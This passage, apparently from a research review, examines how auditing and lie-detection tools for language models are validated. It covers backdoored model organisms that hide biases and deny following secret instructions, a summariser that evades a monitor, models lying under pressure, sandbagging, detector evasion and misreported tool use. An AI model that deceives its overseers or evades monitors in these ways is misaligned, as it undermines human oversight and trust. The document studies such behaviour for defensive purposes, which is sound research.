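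The tools differ too. Integrated training lowered scores most consistently for oracles and steering, and the logit lens was the clearest exception. Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to find their link between health and readability, so both results can be true of the same set of models.

Better health can make an organism's fault easier or harder to detect. Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give biased answers to medical questions, for example by preferring low-intensity treatment for Asian patients or diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis because a patient was a woman. Organisms with the racial bias tended to show more signs of it under the Jacobian lens when their medical accuracy was higher (correlation 0.49), but those with the gender bias tended to show fewer when they were better at conversation (−0.40). Poor health in an organism can therefore raise or lower a tool's score,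 so researchers cannot correct for it by adding a fixed amount.

Researchers also disagree about how to build better organisms. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the fault. Wang and colleagues advise against adding general chat data without a particular need. In all six of their comparisons, adding it made the organisms' reasoning less natural, partly because the models copied the style of the added data. One mixture produced bulleted lists in 11.1% of reasoning samples, compared with 1.5% for the original model. The activations of their medical organisms had almost no readable traces to begin with, so mixing could only make those organisms worse. Whether to add data seems to depend on what is wrong with the organism.

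Wang and colleagues prefer to average the organism's weights with those of the original model:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{organism}}.$$

For one organism with a bias towards aggressive treatment of young patients, the bias was about as frequent at $q=0.8$ as at $q=1$, and became too weak only at 0.6 and below. Moving the organism towards the original model raised its medical accuracy from 82% of the original's to as much as 97%. This is an easy way to make an organism behave more normally, but it doesn't improve training realism, because no real fault would arise from averaging two models. Researchers who choose $q$ by the health measures could also end up with a model that does well on those measures but is odd in some other way.

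### Are the published organisms "fried"?

Arcadia Alignment tested organisms from AuditBench and two other collections and concluded that many were badly damaged, or "fried". Most still did well on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, but they followed instructions less reliably than the models they came from and chose less consistently between outcomes. One AuditBench organism was built from a Qwen model that normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. It used the reasoning format correctly 56% of the time, down from 100% before training, and sometimes filled the reasoning with stray Russian or Chinese words.

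An AuditBench author replied that the team had deliberately trained its organisms without reasoning, because a model that reasons in writing is more likely to reveal its secret. For Qwen, the team had made a conversation format with no place for reasoning, which probably explains the failures. The team used the Qwen models little, and AuditBench's main results come from Llama. The reply answers the point about broken reasoning fairly well, although another commenter had seen similar training damage other reasoning models.

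Fabien Roger, who also works on AI safety, thought the loss of consistent preferences might be a real problem but called the rest of the evidence "quite weak". The drop on MMLU was small except in models trained to be poetic, humorous or flattering, and nobody would expect those models to take an exam normally or follow precise instructions. Arcadia Alignment also found that the organisms were worse at predicting web text, but Roger does not consider this a good measure for a model trained to hold conversations.

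Roger did agree that the organisms' quirks are more obvious than they should be in a hard test of auditing. The strongest evidence for this is that some AuditBench organisms repeat their training data in response to unrelated prompts. When the researchers gave one organism the words "Imagine a world", it continued with a passage about the opaque answers of AI systems like PRISM-4, the fictional model in its training documents. When they asked another what had inspired the author of an unnamed book, its answer was PRISM-4's habit of offering personal praise, the quirk that organism was supposed to hide.

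Across 18,584 completions from document-trained Qwen organisms, 15.2% mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 of these, 41% had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those described the hidden fault as an established fact. This suggests that about 3% of all completions revealed the fault unprompted. If every organism did so at that rate, an auditor who collected 100 random completions would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one such completion.

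The count covers only Qwen, so the Llama organisms may leak training documents at a different rate. But the agent in AuditBench succeeded on most document-trained Llama models when it had them continue plain text, as one would expect if they leaked too. A member of another research team pointed out in reply to the note that tools that work by drawing out such documents would lose this advantage on a model that became deceptive on its own.

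### Faults that disappear during the audit

Some tools fine-tune the model they are testing, which can destroy the fault. In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to follow secret instructions written in code inside a user's message and to deny doing so afterwards. The trained model followed about 81% of these instructions and admitted to it less than 1% of the time.

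Fine-tuning the organism on examples of an assistant admitting its factual mistakes, a method meant to make models more honest, raised its confession rate to 59%. But the organism now obeyed only 8% of the secret instructions, so most of its confessions were false. It also confessed in 28% of conversations that contained no secret instruction.

Fine-tuning on just 500 ordinary instructions and answers also cut obedience from 82% to 8%, so the loss of the behaviour was not due to the honesty examples. A model organism from AuditBench lost its behaviour too, flattering users in 22 of 25 conversations before such training and in none afterwards.

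A commenter suggested that these faults were easy to erase because they were new, arbitrary habits, and that a change to something the model already believed might last longer. Basani and colleagues tried a model that had learned that the singer Ed Sheeran won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this false claim from 77% of answers to 29%, so it was more durable but far from secure. (This model also had a different base, which may account for some of the difference.)

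Researchers can check whether using a tool has removed the fault by measuring the fault again afterward, and they can count a confession only when the model still does what it confesses to. Fine-tuning can be appropriate when the goal is to remove the fault, as in the sandbagging game, where auditors wanted the models to stop underperforming.

### What has to vary before a ranking means anything

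Because the training method matters so much, a benchmark's results can look more reliable than they are if it has many organisms. AuditBench has 56, made by applying four training methods to the same 14 faults. For predicting which tool will work on a fault that arose in some new way, the effective sample size is closer to four than to 56.

Suppose the gap between two tools' success rates varies with a standard deviation of 20 points between training methods, and of 40 points between organisms made by the same method. With $R$ methods and $M$ organisms for each, the standard error of the average gap is

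$$\sqrt{\frac{20^2}{R}+\frac{40^2}{RM}}.$$

| Methods | Organisms per method | Total organisms | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 56 | 11.3 points |
| 4 | 140 | 560 | 10.1 points |
| 14 | 4 | 56 | 7.6 points |

Making ten times as many model organisms by the same four methods barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 56 over 14 methods reduces it by a third. These figures are invented, but the pattern would hold whenever the methods differ substantially. The calculation is optimistic because it treats the methods as a random sample of the ways a fault can arise, when researchers actually choose methods they know how to carry out.

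A benchmark therefore needs several faults, and several training methods, sources of training data and base models for each. Students of DPO organisms were as hard for the oracles as the integrated versions, and they would be easy to add because they don't require anyone to repeat a developer's training. Some organisms should explain themselves truthfully, some falsely and some not at all. Within each comparison, the fault should appear equally often, and the organisms should be about as capable as the model they came from. Szablewski and colleagues never varied the strength of a single quirk, so it would also be useful to make each fault at several strengths and find how weak it can be before a tool misses it.

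The results should then appear separately for each training method, because an average can hide a change in which tool does better. If one tool beats another on conversation-trained organisms, document-trained ones and students alike, an auditor has some reason to prefer it on a model whose history is unknown. If the ranking changes between methods, the better tool depends on how the fault arose, which an auditor usually can't know. Using both tools would then be safer than trusting the one with the higher average, as long as the auditor can handle the extra false alarms.

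## What if nobody can say which test cases are deceptive?

Researchers can check whether they have trained a model to mention submarines by counting how often it does, but they can't count lies in the same way. Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes, and whether it is deceptive also depends on what the model intends. Researchers can therefore build a test case to contain a lie and still be wrong about whether it does.

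### What a label has to establish

To label a transcript as strategic deception in Smith and colleagues' sense, a researcher needs evidence that the model knew the truth and chose its words because of what they would lead the listener to believe.

Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators by its shape, which it can't control. An opossum plays dead by instinct, but only when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think, and would play differently if the opponent thought differently. Safety researchers most need to detect deception like the poker player's, but it can be hard to tell from a reflex. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining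 at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation.

Researchers can run similar experiments on a language model by changing its situation and watching how it responds, but the results are harder to interpret. We can often infer an animal's beliefs from its actions because we know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. With a language model, we are uncertain about both its beliefs and its goals. A chatbot also takes few actions besides producing text, so if it contradicts itself, there may be no other action that shows which statement it believes.

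Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a model learned to summarise loan applications for a second model, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the first model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor didn't catch. The model may have planned to hide its reasons or picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely, but without further investigation nobody can say whether a deception detector should flag the model's behaviour.

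Even if the labels were correct, there might be nothing for a probe to find. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* points out that "deceptive" describes a system in terms of beliefs and desires, which need not correspond to any single variable inside the network. It borrows an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is, as if it were another building.

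### Acting, obeying or changing its mind

Models rarely deceive people unprompted, so researchers usually set up situations that push them towards it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) pressures models to lie and compares their statements with their own beliefs, to measure honesty separately from accuracy. In one case, the prompt casts the model as a secret agent guarding classified documents and suggests how to explain away a security breach. The President then asks whether the documents are safe.

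Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, answered that they were. But its answer began with "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight" and continued like a scene from a novel. The benchmark would label this answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was talking to the President, and an author who writes a lying character isn't trying to fool the reader. When they asked Gemini who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI researcher, but it seldom guessed this about prompts from real users.

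In another test, the model is given a question about viruses and told that a correct answer will help the user build a biological weapon. It must reply with only a letter. A wrong answer to a question it can normally get right looks like a lie told to prevent harm. But Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, often gave the wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. It may have been trying to refuse within the required format, or trying to deceive the user but unable to avoid revealing it.

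A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. A researcher who assumes that Gemini still knows its real identity would count its claim to be Qwen as a lie. But when the team told Gemini to stop role-playing and describe itself, it usually still claimed to be Qwen. The same request almost always made it drop the characters from MASK, and it also made Gemini drop the Qwen identity when the original prompt had said "Pretend you are Qwen". The team concludes that telling Gemini it was Qwen, without asking it to pretend, probably changed its belief, in which case its answer was sincere.

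Labels can also be wrong for more ordinary reasons. In one MASK case, a church has rodents and a visitor asks whether the staff know about them. The model admitted that they did, but invented the reassuring detail that the rodents were nowhere near the sanctuary. MASK checks only the answer about whether the staff knew, so it labels the response honest. Such errors matter much more when someone uses the individual labels to score a detector than they do for the benchmark's original purpose of comparing how often different models lie.

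Cooney and colleagues found a similar problem in a published dataset built on the biological-weapon design. They had another model check the answers that the dataset treated as correct, and it disagreed in 13% of the cases labelled honest and 34% of those labelled lies. The checking model also makes mistakes, but spot checks by hand suggested that many of the dataset's answers were wrong. If the answer treated as correct is wrong, a model that gives the right answer under pressure can be labelled as lying.

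### Five partial ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues consider five remedies. They think all of them are worth pursuing, but that none is enough alone:

| Remedy | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|
| Detect statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intent | Researchers still have to establish the belief, and decide whether fiction counts |
| Take the labels from the model's written reasoning | Deception that the model doesn't write out gets labelled honest |
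| Train a known belief into the model | Someone has to check that the model really holds it |
| Study models in realistic tasks, where they act as well as talk | Each case has more possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically there |
| Hope that detectors developed on simple lies also work on strategic ones | Nobody can test this without examples of strategic deception |

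Cooney and colleagues combined the second and third remedies. They had surveyed seven families of published model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. Their own 13 organisms wrote out the hidden belief in their reasoning and denied it in their answers. Some believed the user was a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender.

To check that this was more than learned phrasing, the researchers set tasks that depended on the belief without mentioning it. For example, they asked the model to translate a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery into French, because French grammar can require a writer to reveal their gender. In tasks like this, the organisms used the gender they had learned 60% of the time with one base model and 78% with the other. The researchers didn't expect 100%, because a model could often give an acceptable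 answer without using the belief.

Three detectors that didn't read the reasoning did badly on these organisms. Their median balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on lies and on honest answers) was 0.50 to 0.65, where guessing gives 0.50. On prompted lies, it was 0.81 to 0.85. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had discarded cases in which the reasoning didn't reveal the belief.

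That advantage is hard to avoid. Proving that a model secretly believes something is a form of lie detection, so researchers can include a lie in the test only if some existing method can expose it. The test therefore leaves out the lies that a developer would most want a new detector to catch, which are those no current method can expose.

### Asking once neutrally and once under pressure

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tried to establish beliefs by questioning. They collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models as follows:

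1. Ask the model a question neutrally, and take its answer as its belief.
2. Ask again under pressure. One prompt, for example, threatened a chess-playing model with deletion if it played too well.
3. If the two answers conflict, treat the second as a possible lie.
4. Give the case to GPT-5, together with the correct answer and details of how the case was made, and let it decide.

About a quarter of the labels changed at the last step. Many of the doubtful cases concerned sycophancy, which is agreeing with users to please them. If a model is unsure, almost any change to the prompt may alter its answer. The original rule counted every change towards the user's opinion as sycophancy, including those that happened by chance. The labels were least stable, at 46%, for cases testing whether a model judges a message differently when the prompt presents it as the model's own.

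It isn't clear how much the review improved the labels. One person checked about ten cases of each of several types, and GPT-5 agreed with that person on all the sycophancy cases, 80% of the factual lies and 60% of the lies told in games. With samples this small, the true agreement rates could be quite different. The check also left out the type with the least stable labels. Hopkins and colleagues write that they find it hard to trust even their best labels.

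They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. They measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random lie above a random honest answer, so guessing gives 0.5. On types of lie that were in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On other types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a model with no special training. Detectors trained on models that denied one ability also caught models that deliberately played bad chess, but training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

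A detector that had learned the general signs of lying should have done better on new types of lies. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that theirs learned superficial features of each situation, such as agreement with the user. They also admit that some of the labels may be wrong. If a model really changes its beliefs when it takes on the role of a company's spokesperson, a detector trained to call its answers lies will learn to recognise a change of role. The poor results are therefore good evidence against this way of training detectors, but they don't show how well the detectors would do on correctly labelled lies.

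A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98 to 0.99 without any fine-tuning. This is encouraging, but GPT-5 produced the labels by judging the same conversations, so the score partly measures how often the two models agree. Both could make the same mistakes about what counts as a lie.

### How many alarms would be right

As with audits of mostly harmless models, most of a lie detector's alarms can be false even if every label is correct. Suppose a detector catches 90% of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, and 1% of all conversations are deceptive. Among 10,000 conversations:

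- 100 are deceptive, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are honest, and the detector flags 495 of them.

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, or about 15%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of conversations that are deceptive, $t$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are right}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

The detector is still useful. An investigator who reads only the flagged conversations will find deception about 15 times as often as one who picks conversations at random. But a single alarm wouldn't prove deception. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

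A few wrong labels make it very hard to measure a rate that low. Suppose the 5% came from a test in which 50 of 1,000 conversations labelled honest set off the detector. If 40 of the 1,000 were really deceptive, the detector would be expected to catch 36 of them. Those 36 alarms would be correct, but they would count as mistakes in the test. The other 14 alarms would be the only false ones among the 960 truly honest conversations, so the real false alarm rate would be about 1.5% rather than 5%.

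Wrong labels can also make a detector look better than it is. Suppose the researchers labelled role-play as deception, and the detector learned to flag it. The test counts these alarms as successes. If 10% of honest conversations in real use are role-play and the detector flags 80% of them, its false-alarm rate there is 12.5%, even if it flags only 5% of the rest. The table assumes that the detector catches 90% of real deception in every case:

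| What is behind a measured false-alarm rate of 5% | Real rate in use | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Every label is correct | 5% | 15% |
| 40 of 1,000 "honest" cases are deceptive | 1.5% | 38% |
| The test counts role-play as deception | 12.5% | 7% |

From the test score alone, a developer couldn't tell which row applied.

The results also depend on the threshold, the score at which the detector raises an alarm. When Cooney and colleagues repeated an earlier study of a probe, they found that the study's code didn't set the threshold the way the study described. With the threshold corrected to give false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in one test instead of 96%. An AUROC doesn't reveal this kind of problem, because it measures only how well a detector ranks the cases.

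### Looking for falsehoods instead of intentions

Some researchers think they can still make progress on lie detection if they set intent aside and test only whether a model says something it believes to be false. For many simple factual statements, they can test what a model believes by asking in different ways and checking whether it uses the information in other tasks. Knowing that a model disbelieves its own answer would also be valuable, whatever its reason for giving it.

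Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Telling FIBS*. They accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes a fact: the conversation clearly states it, the model states it when a source of pressure is removed, or training required the model to learn it. Most of their 163,016 training examples rely on the first kind. If a tool reports that a program crashed and the model then tells the user that it ran, the transcript alone is enough to label the statement false.

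They estimate that 0.74% of these labels are wrong, based on asking another language model to apply a similar definition. This low rate shows that the labels mostly fit the definition, which assumes that a model believes what its conversation clearly states. The secret agent's prompt clearly stated that there had been a breach, but Gemini may have treated that as fiction. Even a 0.74% error rate can matter when the target false alarm rate is 1%. If the same share of "honest" labels in a test were wrong, the false alarm rate of a detector that caught most lies would appear about 0.7 percentage points higher.

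Their most convincing test used two model organisms that both denied having the same hidden goal. One had been trained to have it, so only its denial was a lie. The researchers removed the written reasoning so that the transcripts had the same structure. Their best probe still told the two models' denials apart with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

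No tool that reads only the denial could do this. Hollinsworth and colleagues also report that their probes work very well in the setting where Cooney and colleagues' probes had failed, so the earlier failure wasn't due only to bad labels. The result still depends on the claim that training gave one model a belief about its own goal. The probe's success makes that claim more plausible, because a probe trained on ordinary falsehoods would be unlikely to react to a denial that the model didn't represent as false. That success is weaker evidence about a model that developed a goal without anyone training it to.

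Most tests don't have this kind of control, and a detector can pass them without detecting lies. EleutherAI entered a lie-detection contest in July 2026 in which most of the lies were factual claims. Its black-box method had a small trusted model answer each question itself, then judge whether the suspect model's reply was accurate and honest. The method reached an average AUROC of 0.926. EleutherAI asks how far this counts as lie detection. Fact-checking relies on the checker knowing the answer, but lie detectors are most valuable for questions the checker can't answer. The method would also struggle with a model that misled people by omission, without making any clearly false claim.

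### Letting the rules decide

A game can test a lie detector without anyone having to label which statements are lies. Smith and colleagues propose a game in which lying well helps a player win. Two equally good players should each win about half the time. If one gets a lie detector and starts winning more often, the detector is probably useful. Over 400 games, chance would usually keep a player's share of wins between 45% and 55%, so winning 60% would be strong evidence that the detector helps.

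In February 2026, about 25 researchers met to discuss how to test such tools. *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* (2026) reports that one group ranked around 30 proposals and placed social deception games, such as Liar's Poker, among the best. In a bluffing game, researchers can check a player's claim about its own hand against the cards, which the player has seen. The group considered transcripts of models lying on instruction too easy or too unrealistic to be informative.

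Even when a game settles which statements are lies, it can be unclear what the detector has learned. In Werewolf, where a few players secretly work against the rest, the werewolves do most of the lying, so a detector could learn to recognise werewolves instead of lies. Smith and colleagues suggest testing the detector on related games with different rules. They also found that current models may struggle to lie without writing out their reasoning, which makes lies easy to detect if the detector has access to that reasoning. Every player also expects bluffing, so a model may represent it differently from deceiving its developers.

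The workshop group's favourite proposal was a contest between two teams. One team trains a model to carry out a secret task without setting off a monitor built by the other team, which may question the model. The organisers know whether the model did the task, so they can score the monitor without having to determine what the model believed. This is enough for the weak hope that Cooney and colleagues describe, but not for the strong one, which requires claims about what a model believes.

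Nearly all participants agreed that a study of deception detection must explain how it established ground truth. Most did not want to require every study to test what happens when developers train a model against the detector, which they saw as a separate research question. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) found that such training can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector, depending on the conditions, so a detector that was valid before training may not be valid afterwards.

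## Can a tool be checked without labels, or with labels that come later?

When nobody knows which statements are lies, researchers can still run several lie detectors on the same statements and compare the results. Medical researchers have used this idea for decades. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate different observers' error rates in a patient's record when the correct entries are unknown. Their method starts with a guess at the correct entries, such as the majority's answer, and uses it to estimate each observer's error rates. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

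### Solving for accuracy

In a simple case, the calculation takes only a few lines. Suppose three judges, which could be people or detectors, answer the same yes-or-no questions. Half of the correct answers are yes, each judge is as likely to be wrong about a yes as about a no, and the judges make their mistakes independently. Write yes as +1 and no as −1. If we multiply a judge's answer by the correct answer, we get +1 when the judge is right and −1 when the judge is wrong. For a judge with accuracy $p$, the average is

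$$a = 2p-1,$$

which is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a perfect judge.

We can't calculate this average without the correct answers, but we can multiply two judges' answers together. The product is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree, and its average for judges $i$ and $j$ is

$$m_{ij} = a_i a_j.$$

This works because two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) proves a more general version that also covers questions where one answer is more common than the other.

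Suppose the judges' true accuracies are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so their values of $a$ are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. An investigator who doesn't know this sees only how often they agree:

| Judges | How often they agree | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 74% | 0.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 66% | 0.32 |
| 2 and 3 | 62% | 0.24 |

Three pairs give three equations, which the investigator can solve:

$$a_1=\sqrt{\frac{m_{12}\,m_{13}}{m_{23}}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.48\times 0.32}{0.24}}=0.8.$$

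The first judge's accuracy is therefore 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two judges, which correspond to accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7. The negative square root fits the data equally well and gives accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the investigator also has to assume that most of the judges do better than guessing.

Two judges supply only one equation, which is too few for this calculation. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved the problem for two medical tests by using two groups of people with different rates of the disease. They applied the method to two tuberculosis skin tests, using data on 555 people from an American school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. Among 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, the tests missed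 3.0% and 3.3%. The figures agree well, although these patients came from the same study as the sanatorium group.

A developer could try this with two lie detectors and two sets of conversations, one with more lies than the other. But the method assumes each detector has the same error rates in both sets. If the lies in one set were also subtler, the estimates would be wrong.

### Mistakes that judges share

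Independence is the hardest assumption to justify. Suppose some of the questions are traps that fool all three judges, while each judge's overall accuracy stays the same because they do better on the other questions. The judges now agree more often, and the calculation attributes this to accuracy:

| Judge | True accuracy | Estimate with no traps | Estimate with 5% traps | Estimate with 10% traps |
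|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 94.7% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 85.3% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 75.3% | 80.3% |

The estimates rise by about the share of traps, because the calculation in effect counts the shared mistakes as correct answers.

When only some of the judges share mistakes, the estimates can even rank the judges in the wrong order. If the first judge's mistakes are independent but the other two are both wrong on 10% of the questions, instead of the 6% expected by chance, the calculation gives accuracies of 81%, 89% and 76%. It wrongly ranks the second judge above the first. A developer comparing three detectors this way could discard the best one because the two worse ones share a weakness.

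Language models often make the same mistakes when they act as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Weighting the judges' votes, including by Dawid and Skene's method, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

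*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. On a dataset of chatbot answers compared for safety, the models matched the labels 71% of the time on average, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.60. Three judges with these figures would agree with one another on about 84% of the questions, and the calculation above would put their accuracy at 91% instead of 71%. Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the dataset's labels, in which case the true gap would be smaller. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share. This is good advice when such examples exist, but it still requires labels.

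Statistical checks can't reliably replace those examples. With three judges, the three agreement rates determine the three accuracies, so there is no information left to test whether the judges' errors are independent. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four medical tests, two of which made related errors in people with the disease. The usual checks detected a problem in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the datasets, but they identified the right pair of tests in only 10% to 12% and wrongly identified the other two in 50% to 65%.

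Treating one imperfect test as perfect doesn't solve the problem either. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that this biased the estimates in every scenario they simulated. They recommend models that allow for shared errors even when researchers aren't sure there are any, because doing so reduces precision only slightly.

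Even a model of shared errors can't establish what the judges are responding to. Parisi and colleagues consider a "cartel", a group of judges who all aim at the same set of false answers. A small cartel among many honest judges leaves a recognisable pattern in the agreement rates. Within the cartel, the formula keeps the same form, but each member's accuracy is measured against the cartel's answers. If every judge belongs to the cartel, the investigator gets a good estimate of how well the judges match those false answers. Judges can form a cartel without coordinating. For example, three detectors that all report what experts believe, like the human simulator in the SmartVault example, could receive high accuracy estimates and still fail wherever the experts are wrong.

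Disagreement supports firmer conclusions. If two judges give different answers to a question with only one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this reasoning to whole sets of answers. In one example, GPT-4 and a group of researchers each judged 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the better answer or a tie. Their totals for each verdict differed so much that the two judges could not both have been more than 50% accurate on every type of verdict, whatever the correct verdicts were. The proof doesn't assume that the judges' errors are independent. It doesn't identify the worse judge, but disagreement between safety tools is still a good reason to investigate. No such proof can establish that judges who agree are right, so agreement is a weak reason to stop investigating.

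### Ruling out one wrong answer

Experts who can't identify the correct answer may still be able to reject a wrong one. A cardiologist may be confident that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such partial labels to measure a model's accuracy. Their procedure is for questions with $K$ possible answers, each in a different specialist's field:

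1. For each question, choose one of the $K$ specialists at random.
2. Ask whether the correct answer is the one in that specialist's field.
3. If the specialist says yes, record that option as correct. If not, record it as ruled out.

Whenever the model is wrong, it has picked one of the $K-1$ wrong options, and the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of them. A model with accuracy $A$ therefore picks the ruled-out option at a rate of $r=(1-A)/(K-1)$, which gives

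$$A = 1-(K-1)\,r.$$

Suppose each of 800 patients has one of four diseases. The chosen specialist says yes for 200 patients and no for 600. Among those 600, the model picks the ruled-out disease 60 times, so $r$ is 10%. The model's accuracy is therefore $1-3\times 0.1$, or 70%, which can be calculated without diagnosing any of the 600 patients.

A partial label provides less information than a correct answer. The standard error in this example is about 3.7 percentage points, compared with 1.9 if the researchers had known all 600 diagnoses. To match the precision of ordinary labels, researchers need $1+(K-2)/A$ times as many partial ones, where $K$ is the number of answer choices and $A$ is the model's accuracy. That is nearly four times as many here, but 71 times for a model that gets 20% of 16-choice questions right.

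On a benchmark of medical exam questions, estimates from 300 partial labels averaged 92.67% over three runs, compared with 92.66% from the full answer key. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, the average was 77%, compared with 78% from the full key, but the standard deviation across the three runs was about 12 points. Yin and colleagues generated the partial labels from the correct answers, so these experiments test the formula but not the reliability of real specialists.

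The specialist must be chosen at random. If experts instead ruled out whichever option looked most absurd, a competent model would almost never pick it, and its estimated accuracy would be close to 100% however often it picked more plausible wrong answers. Specialists' mistakes also have a magnified effect on the estimate. If 2% of the ruled-out diseases in the example were actually correct, the model would pick a ruled-out disease about 11.2% of the time, and its estimated accuracy would fall from 70% to 66%.

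Partial labels help when the necessary expertise exists but no one person has all of it. They don't help when no specialist could recognise the right answer, or when the question is whether a model is lying, because that question has only two possible answers and ruling out one is the same as knowing the other.

### Forecasts that a developer can check after release

Some answers become available later. Nobody knows before release how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary use, but its developer can measure this afterwards and compare it with a forecast. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI:

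1. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. They had the new model write the next reply.
3. A grader, which was another language model, looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. The rates it found were the forecast.
4. After release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations.

Across several releases, when the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts predicted the direction of the change correctly 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed the forecast before looking at the outcome, although they had updated the method after the model's release. That forecast was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

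The worst error was in predicting "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. Without the later measurements, they would not have known how large the error was. The main cause seems to have been a difference between the system that generated the test replies and the one that served real users. Williams and colleagues have since changed the system.

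Outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether public conversations could replace them. They used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, to predict how often five OpenAI models would fail. For three of the newer models, the predictions were within a factor of about three of the true rates on average. Across all five, 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11. The true rates differed by a factor of up to 10,000, so the predictions help to distinguish common failures from rare ones. They are much less useful for deciding whether a particular rate is low enough for release.

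The prediction errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected with agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out multi-step tasks, as in the other categories. The six included lying about tools and misrepresenting whether work was finished. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, which give a model few opportunities for this kind of misbehaviour. Unusually, the researchers could measure how well a transfer assumption held, and it held much better for ordinary chat than for the tasks where a deceptive model could do more damage.

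But the same grader produced both the predictions and the later labels, so the comparison tests whether OpenAI can predict the grader's verdicts, which may be wrong. If the grader misses well-hidden deception both before and after release, the two rates will match and both will be too low. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that detecting deceptive behaviour often depends on the model revealing its intent in its written reasoning.

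Rare failures are another problem, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. A developer can check its forecasts against each new release, but a run of good forecasts for gradual changes is weak evidence that its forecasts will be accurate for a model with a major new ability.

### Faults that nobody trained in

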